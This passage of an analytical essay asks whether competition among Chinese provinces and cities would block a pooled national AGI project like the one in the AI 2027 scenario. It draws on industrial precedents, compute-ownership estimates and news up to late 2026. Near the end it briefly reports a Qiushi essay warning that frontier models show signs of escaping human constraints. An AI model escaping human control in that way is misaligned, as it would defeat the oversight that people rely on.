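The provinces helped build the bomb, even though many had recently been running their own atomic projects. Jiang (2025), in *Practice, characteristics, and implications of national science and technology system*, counts 26 ministries, 20 provinces and more than 900 factories, research institutes and universities that took part. More than 30 factories and institutes in Sichuan made all the equipment for a later test reactor. A unified project can therefore use workplaces across the country, as long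 as one body decides what each one does.

To concentrate its resources, the state suspended its nuclear submarine project in the early 1960s and postponed one of its two routes to bomb material. It also stopped or cut back work on atomic power, medicine and farming. A national AGI project would probably impose similar losses on companies that now use their chips to serve customers.

Jiang, a former party official at a nuclear plant, admires the programme and wants Beijing to bring back the special committee for today's advanced weapons. He says little about what the effort took from other parts of a very poor country. But the dates are well established, and they show that this was the fastest of the concentrations described here. Merging the institutes took about two years, and the first bomb test came less than two years after the committee began work.

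The committee did, however, have trained staff to build on. The country's main atomic institute had grown from 377 technical staff in 1956 to almost 1,900 staff with higher education in 1960. The scientists worked for the state, which could send them to a remote base at short notice, and the committee had no private companies to compensate or persuade.

### The cases side by side

| Industry | Local entrants | What localities provided | Beijing's main tools | Time taken | What survived |
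|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric cars | 487 in an official tally; 12 fully licensed in 2019 | Land, loans, shares | Licences, then pressure to end price wars | Unfinished after 11 years | About 100 makers, led by BYD |
| Chips | About 50 large manufacturers by 2019, not all local projects | Land, shares, over 300 billion yuan in funds | National fund, closer supervision | Unfinished after 12 years | SMIC, Yangtze Memory and others |
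| Rare earths | No reliable total; inspectors checked 415 firms in a campaign that ended in 2017 | Processing zones, tolerance of illegal mines | Quotas, closures, mergers | 15 years to reach six groups, about 20 to reach two | Two state-owned conglomerates |
| Nuclear research | No total; institutes in Xi'an, Wuhan, Guangzhou and elsewhere | Local research institutes | Mergers, a committee under the premier | About two years | A few institutes and a weapons programme |

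In electric cars, wasteful local investment preceded the rise of strong companies, but HSMC and Sailin left very little behind. In both nuclear research and chips, a central programme ran alongside duplicated local efforts and achieved important results before the duplication ended, or without ending it. This is the most relevant precedent for a unified AGI effort, because Beijing was able to concentrate on one part of an industry without first ending duplication across the whole industry.

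### The failures that are missing

These industries are a biased sample because all of them became famous. Business writers celebrate Hefei's investment in NIO as the "Hefei model". Nanjing has received less attention. It attracted five electric car start-ups between 2016 and 2025, and a newspaper article that Lu and Ma cite describes all five as failures.

Local governments also have reasons to hide their losses. KrASIA's *Out of bargaining chips* quotes an investor in the Yangtze River Delta as saying that when a chip project turns out to be a fraud, local governments "absorb the losses, and stop talking about it". HSMC's troubles became public because its district published the project's funding gap.

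The same bias affects accounts of central projects. The bomb succeeded, so historians cite it as proof of what China can do when it concentrates its resources. The car policy of the 1990s and the rare earth plan of 2002 were also attempts at concentration, and neither worked as Beijing intended.

### How AI differs

AI 2027 depicts China pooling most of its AI compute and leading researchers in about a year. No commercial industry in the table consolidated nearly that fast. But consolidating for a national AGI project would be a smaller task than reducing 487 carmakers to ten, because the project would need only a few companies and most of the best chips, and would not have to close every small data centre.

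Chips also lose value much faster than car plants or mines. A city can keep an old car factory open for years, but a computing centre with five-year-old chips is of little use for training a leading model. If the AI industry took as long to consolidate as rare earths did, China would replace its chips three or four times along the way.

Fast replacement and growth also make it easier for Beijing to gain control of computing capacity without taking chips that cities already have. China's AI computing capacity rose by 146 per cent in the year to September 2026, so that year's increase made up about 59 per cent of the total. If Beijing had sent 80 per cent of the new capacity to one project, the project would have ended the year with about 47 per cent of the country's compute. Companies and cities waiting for new chips would still have objected strongly.

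Beijing can also direct deliveries of advanced chips more easily because very few manufacturers make them. Carmakers could buy steel and batteries from many suppliers, so local governments only had to get around the licences. But scarcity also makes evasion more profitable. When Beijing cut rare earth quotas in 2010, the export price of one metal oxide rose from about $25 to $340 a kilogram in little more than a year, and smuggling grew as well. Companies that badly need chips would likewise pay high prices for any sold outside central allocation.

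The hardest difference for Beijing to overcome is ownership. It merged rare earth groups and atomic institutes that already belonged to the state, whereas most of China's leading AI developers are private. Lu and Ma see the same alliance between cities and private companies in AI as in electric cars. They write that DeepSeek thrived under Hangzhou's protection while some central leaders were criticising hedge funds, including the kind that created it. Beijing can stop a private company's plans, as it did with Ant Group's share listing, but it did not merge competing private companies and then get good research from them in any of these earlier industries.

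## Does local competition count against a unified AGI effort?

The argument that local competition will keep China from merging its AI research has four steps. Local governments control resources that a unified AGI effort would need. They have good reasons to keep those resources to themselves. Beijing cannot quickly override them. A merger is therefore unlikely in the late 2020s.

Cities own data centres, fight to keep companies, and have got around central guidance on computing, so each of the first three steps is true of some resources. But the conclusion follows only if all three are true of the same resources, and if the project cannot do without them.

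### What local governments hold

Local governments and their firms probably own a fairly small share of China's AI compute, perhaps 10 to 20 per cent, and few of the largest clusters. In *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025), the consultancy Sinolytics counts more than 30 cities building AI centres, but technology companies and state-owned enterprises lead the construction.

Even a province that specialises in data centres has little compute by the standards of AI 2027. American Affairs projects that Guizhou will reach 190 EFLOPS this year across more than 50 data centres, which it equates with about 47,000 Nvidia H100 chips. That count is low because it rates each H100 at its top speed for low-precision arithmetic. At the usual 1 PFLOPS per chip, Guizhou would have the equivalent of 190,000. Either figure is less than a tenth of the two million that AI 2027 places at Tianwan. Companies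 such as Huawei and Tencent also run some of Guizhou's data centres.

The companies also have far more money. Alibaba made capital investments of 67.7 billion yuan in the quarter that ended in June 2026, Tencent 52.8 billion and Baidu 11.4 billion, according to Caixin Global's *Chinese cloud firms' AI spending to trail US peers* (2026). The compute voucher budgets of Shanghai, Shenzhen, Hangzhou and Hohhot together equal about one day of the three companies' combined spending. At that rate, the companies would spend roughly $78 billion in a year, close to the estimated cost of the Tianwan site. Not all of the money buys chips, and some of it may go abroad. But Beijing would seek funds from these companies long before it asked a county government.

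Governments also own parts of the laboratories. WireScreen (2026), a data company, traced 18 government bodies to a combined 18.1 per cent of the Beijing company of Moonshot, a leading model developer. They invested through funds and partnerships, so none appears on the direct share register. The national pension fund accounts for 7.4 percentage points of the total, so local bodies can hold at most 10.7 per cent. A stake that size gives a city an interest in Moonshot's value but little power to block decisions about its future.

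Land and permits are a better case for the argument, since every data centre has to be built in some local government's district, but competition between provinces would probably make a site for an AGI project easier to find. A single national project needs only a few sites, and many local leaders would want to host one. Shaanxi province built 22 large data centres and three industrial parks even though Beijing had not chosen it as a hub for Eastern Data, Western Compute. The Strategist cites it as one of the provinces that expanded in the hope of becoming a future hub.

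The Strategist argues that fragmentation seriously constrains Chinese AI, and that incompatible chips and standards, a shortage of skilled operators and slow links between regions have undermined the plan for a unified computing network. This is a strong objection to any project that would need every chip in the country, but a weaker one to a project that would use only a few dozen large clusters.

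### What local officials would want

*PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism* (Fu 2025) describes local enthusiasm for AI and several Chinese experts' warnings about it. The party secretary of Guangxi, a southern region with a small AI industry, declared that it "cannot be absent" from the field. Tan Tieniu of the Chinese Academy of Sciences said there was no need for every province and city to duplicate the work, and warned of overcapacity and bad debts. Pan Helin, an economist on an MIIT expert committee, worried that local tax breaks and direct investment would have the same result.

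These people are well placed to know, and Fu thinks stronger regulation would be uneven and difficult to achieve across the provinces. But Tan and Pan are complaining about waste, and neither says a province would obstruct a national project. Bad debts could even make pooling chips easier, because a city losing money on a half-empty computing centre has good reason to sell its chips to the central government.

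Local officials would have much more reason to resist losing a company. On 8 October 2026, the first working day after the national holiday, Guangdong's party secretary, Huang Kunming, visited Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen and met its chairman, Pony Ma, and its chief AI scientist, Shunyu Yao. ChinaTechNews.com's *Guangdong Bets Big on Industrial AI* (2026) reports that the province wants Tencent's models in its factories, and that Guangdong's core AI industry exceeded 300 billion yuan in 2025, about a quarter of the national total. A project that moved Yao's team to a guarded compound in another province would take away a team Guangdong is counting on.

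The companies would object too. David Lin's *Forged in a Knife Fight* (2026) argues that Beijing is struggling to impose order on China's domestic AI market. In May 2024 ByteDance cut the price of its Doubao model by 99 per cent, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed within days. Two years later DeepSeek made permanent a 75 per cent price cut on its V4-Pro model. Companies also poach one another's researchers, sometimes with offers worth millions. Besides price cuts and poaching, Lin describes a third kind of involution, in which provincial governments compete by backing rival AI companies.

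The first two kinds would continue even without local subsidies. The evidence for the third is weaker. Lin cites American Affairs for the claim that more than 30 provincial governments are funding rival champions, but that article describes far fewer places and says Guizhou has no frontier model company. Lin's example of Anhui is better, because the province's AI plan gives regional competition as the reason for its investments and does not mention national security as a justification.

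Rival companies have some financial ties that could help in a merger. WireScreen found that Tencent has invested in all five of the start-ups known as the "AI tigers", and Alibaba in three. Alibaba is the largest outside shareholder of one of them, MiniMax, with 12.6 per cent. So far, both companies have used these stakes to profit from competitors while still developing their own frontier models.

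Two other accounts say Beijing largely wants this competition. American Affairs argues that the central government steers it through matching funds and national plans. *China's Approach to AI* (Yu 2026) calls the system "managed pluralism" and quotes an official slogan that the government builds the stage and enterprises put on the show. The state plans the energy, data centres, chips and education, and companies use them to compete.

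If American Affairs and Yu are right, a merger would require the leadership to abandon a method it believes is working. This is a better argument against a merger than local obstruction, since the competition has produced several strong laboratories. But policy can change quickly when leaders change their minds, and American Affairs says the central government has not yet decided on a single approach to AI.

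### What Beijing can override

In *China's AI Development Trajectory*, Bartley (2025) argues that security concerns are weakening China's fragmented system. In Bartley's hybrid model, local governments keep their freedom in industries that matter mainly for growth, while the party takes direct control of technologies it considers strategic, such as chips and AI. Decentralisation worked as long as China could buy what it lacked from abroad. American export bans ended that, and local subsidies could not replace the missing chips.

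The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker. Bartley dates the shift to after 2022, but one of the two official documents used to illustrate it, an MIIT plan for data centres, came out in 2021. Bartley also counts Xi's complaint of July 2025 as a clampdown on local autonomy, although cities kept issuing vouchers and building data centres afterwards. In semiconductors, the main example, Beijing wanted domestic production to meet 70 per cent of China's needs by 2025, and had reached about 30 per cent by 2024. This gap explains why Beijing might want more control, but it does not establish that more control would work.

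Johnson says AGI ranks near the top of an increasingly centralised planning system that mobilises state institutions, elite laboratories and companies together. Some of his best evidence comes from local competitions. In December 2023 Inner Mongolia held a "general AI" contest in Ulanqab that drew more than 120 enterprises. Days later Anhui co-hosted another in Wuhu, with over 300 teams and provincial subsidies for some winning projects that settled in Anhui. Johnson regards such events as local trials of a central policy, but they also look very much like ordinary efforts to attract investment under the AGI label.

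Both descriptions can be accurate, because a province that wants to attract companies will use whatever language Beijing favours. Johnson makes a good case that the leadership takes AGI seriously. But he expects more detailed targets and new national programmes, with companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance turning breakthroughs into products. That would be a large state effort, and the companies could remain separate throughout.

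Beijing's treatment of foreign chips shows its power over these companies most clearly. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the US government approved shipments of 879,000 advanced AI chips for Chinese companies, including 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba and 43,000 for Baidu, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). The companies still needed Beijing's permission to import the chips, which no provincial leader could grant. Some of the richest firms in China had to wait for that permission, even though they were complaining of a chip shortage.

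Customs officers alone can enforce a ban at the border, but orders that depend on other people's continued cooperation have worked less well. The Strategist reports that Beijing has ruled out new large data centres in cities where existing ones run at less than half capacity, yet Sheng Songcheng and colleagues were still asking for a similar ban in September 2026.

An order to merge research would be harder to enforce than either. Tencent's managers could send their second-best researchers, or attend every meeting and keep quiet about what they had learned. Even routine transfers have been difficult in China. Fu cites a 2021 complaint by Xue Lan, a dean at Tsinghua University, that people who wanted to leave a company for a university post were often refused permission. A committee under the top leadership could waive such rules, just as the committee that ran the nuclear weapons programme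 could move staff between ministries, but it would have much more trouble getting rivals to share what they know.

### Half of China's AI compute without the local centres

In AI 2027, the national project starts with almost half of China's AI compute. Whether Beijing could gather that much without using local data centres depends on who owns the country's compute, and nobody publishes a full breakdown. Even Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, which estimates the holdings of individual American companies, groups all Chinese customers together.

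The ownership shares in this table are therefore assumptions. The local share ranges from 5 per cent to a third, which is roughly consistent with the evidence on capacity. The four large private firms are Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu.

| | Low local share | Middle | High local share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local governments and their firms | 5% | 15% | 33% |
| Central state firms, mainly telecom operators | 25% | 25% | 20% |
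| Four large private firms | 45% | 40% | 32% |
| Everyone else | 25% | 20% | 15% |
| **Needed to reach half of the national total:** | | | |
| from all owners except local ones | 53% of their compute | 59% | 75% |
| from central state firms and the four private firms only | 71% of their compute | 77% | 96% |

In the middle case, local centres hold 15 per cent of the national compute. Beijing needs 50 per cent, which it could get by using 59 per cent of the compute held elsewhere. It would need the local centres only if they held more than half of the national total, and no evidence suggests that they do.

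Reaching half would still be very hard on the companies. They use their chips to serve customers, and could not hand over three-quarters of them without closing or shrinking popular products. If, in the middle case, the telecom operators and other central firms gave up 80 per cent of their compute and the four private firms gave up 60 per cent, the two groups would contribute 20 and 24 per cent of the national total, or 44 per cent together. Beijing would have to find the other 6 percentage points among smaller companies or in the cities.

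In the high case, the cities matter much more. Central firms and the four private companies would have to give up nearly everything, so Beijing would almost certainly need either local centres or many small owners. The strength of the argument from local competition therefore depends on a figure that outsiders don't have.

Beijing could also leave existing chips alone and redirect new ones. At the recent growth rate, a year's new chips make up 59 per cent of the total. If Beijing left 15 per cent of the new chips to local centres and took the rest for the project, the project would just reach half of the total. This would barely affect the cities, but Alibaba and Tencent would get no new chips for a year. If Beijing spread the change over two years and growth continued at the same pace, the project would need only 60 per cent of the new chips.

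A smaller project would be easier still. A tenth of China's capacity in September 2026 was about 259 EFLOPS, or roughly 260,000 H100s on paper. In all three cases, central state firms alone have at least twice that. Such a project would fall well short of AI 2027's description, though it could put many of China's best researchers under one direction.

The chips Beijing could requisition most easily are not the ones leading laboratories most want. Guang Yang, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, says in Tomás's *China's reported AIDC plan could put telcos at center of AI ecosystem* that private companies dominate China's AI industry. The telecom operators rely largely on Chinese chips, and their AI centres get less use than competitors' centres with Nvidia chips. Moving work from Nvidia's software to a Chinese system is complicated and slow.

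Some of the best chips that Chinese companies control are outside mainland China. The United States has reportedly licensed up to 100,000 Nvidia H200 chips for each of several companies, but most must stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). American Affairs notes that Chinese companies have built data centres in Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia to make up for the shortage at home. Beijing cannot collect those chips at a site next to a Chinese nuclear plant. This hinders pooling, but the cause is US policy, not anything local officials did.

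### What had happened by December 2026

AI 2027 projects that by mid-2026 China's leader will have committed to nationalising AI research and the Tianwan site will have been receiving over 80 per cent of new chips. It projects that companies will be sharing model weights by the end of the year.

No merger of leading Chinese laboratories had become public by early December 2026, though a merger or an order to share research could have been kept secret. Public news from the industry suggests that the number of competitors is growing. In October, The Information's *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* described large companies from other parts of the technology business, including the phone maker Xiaomi and the delivery company Meituan, that were developing their own language models.

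That month DeepSeek was also raising at least $12 billion, with Tencent among its backers, as Peng (2026) reported in *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split*. Tencent would be unlikely to invest in a company it expected the state to absorb within months, though it may know no more about Beijing's plans than anyone else. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* describes DeepSeek as now partially state-owned. State shareholders might make it easier for Beijing to direct the company, but they could also lose money if it were absorbed into a larger project.

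Chinese companies do share model weights, though in a way that AI 2027 did not describe. Zhou Li's *From Technological Change to Global Governance* (2026) lists three recent open-weight releases: Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July, DeepSeek's V4 Pro in August, and GLM-5.3 from Zhipu (Z.ai). Any Chinese laboratory can download and study these models, so rivals already have part of what AI 2027 expected them to gain from a merger. However, the companies publish the weights by choice, and American laboratories can download them too. A company that publishes its weights can also still keep its training data and its next model private.

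China comes closest to allocating chips centrally when it rations imports from Nvidia. In July, officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy some H200 chips, but had not yet decided how many to allow, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). A summary published with that report adds that companies had to state how many they wanted and why, and that the total might be under 200,000.

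By August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received 10,000 H200 chips, Moon (2026) reported in *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips*, citing the Financial Times. In September, MIIT asked ByteDance, Alibaba and others for their plans to buy another Nvidia chip, the RTX PRO 5500, and told some companies it intended to approve the purchases, according to *China weighs allowing ByteDance, Alibaba to buy new Nvidia chips, report says* (2026).

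Beijing could use the same procedure to steer chips to a national project, because companies already explain their needs and wait for a quota. So far it has done nearly the opposite, giving equal lots to two competitors. The 20,000 chips in those lots are less than 1 per cent of national AI capacity. The government also seems to be rationing imports mainly to protect Chinese chipmakers and limit security risks.

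The draft plan for a 2 trillion yuan computing network, run mostly by state telecom operators, could matter more in the long run. Yang thinks the network could give the operators the central place in Chinese AI that private companies now have. If Beijing carries out the plan, the central state's share in the ownership example would grow year by year. A later AGI project would then need fewer chips from private companies, and fewer still from cities. But building a network for many customers would not commit Beijing to such a project.

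The leadership's view of AGI may also be changing. On 16 November 2026 Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *How to Respond to the Real Challenges of Global AI Governance*, an essay signed Qing Yuan. It warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals people don't expect and might even threaten human survival. The journal's website repeated the warning on 27 November.

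*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment said an essay in the Chinese Communist Party's main theory journal contained the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative a Chinese outlet. The post cautions that some readers may see the essay as the journal's own opinion rather than a change of policy. AI 2027 and *Situational Awareness* both describe a big Chinese effort beginning when the leadership realises how important AGI is, and the essay is some evidence that people near the top are thinking about it.

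The essay is about international governance, however, and does not propose a national project or discuss merging laboratories, pooling compute or allocating chips. Its criticism of fragmentation refers to the many overlapping global forums on AI. It recommends shared safety research, early-warning systems, and cooperation in areas such as public health, and says governments should leave industry reasonable room to experiment. A leadership that came to fear losing control of AI might want one laboratory it could watch closely, or it might prefer to slow down several.

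### Late or impossible

Some of the events AI 2027 expected may still happen, but later. AI Futures Project has estimated that AI progress was running at about 58 to 66 per cent of the scenario's pace. The table moves the scenario's Chinese events later to match this slower pace, counting from its publication in April 2025.

| Event in the scenario | Original date | Date at the slower pace |
|---|---|---|
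| China starts nationalising AI research | Mid-2026 | First half of 2027 |
| Companies share model weights | End of 2026 | Late 2027 or early 2028 |
| The collective has almost all of China's AI compute | August 2027 | Late 2028 to spring 2029 |

On the adjusted dates, nothing should have happened yet. But politics doesn't necessarily slow down at the same rate as technology. In the scenario, the trigger is a Chinese leader's reaction to falling behind, which could come early, late or not at all.

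The absence of a merger should therefore lower the estimated chance of one, and lower it more for forecasters who expected it sooner. A forecaster might have put the chance of a merger by the end of 2029 at 30 per cent. If only 5 of those 30 points fell before December 2026, the estimate should now be about 26 per cent. If 15 of them did, it should be about 18 per cent. The absence of a merger counts more heavily against a forecast that took the original dates literally.

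None of this is evidence that a merger cannot happen. The best evidence would be a serious attempt that failed, such as an order to hand over researchers that Guangdong or Zhejiang delayed for a year. As far as is publicly known, Beijing has never given such an order. Local officials have evaded informal guidance on data centres and ignored warnings about waste, but they have not had to choose between keeping a local AI company and obeying a direct order from the top leadership to give it up.
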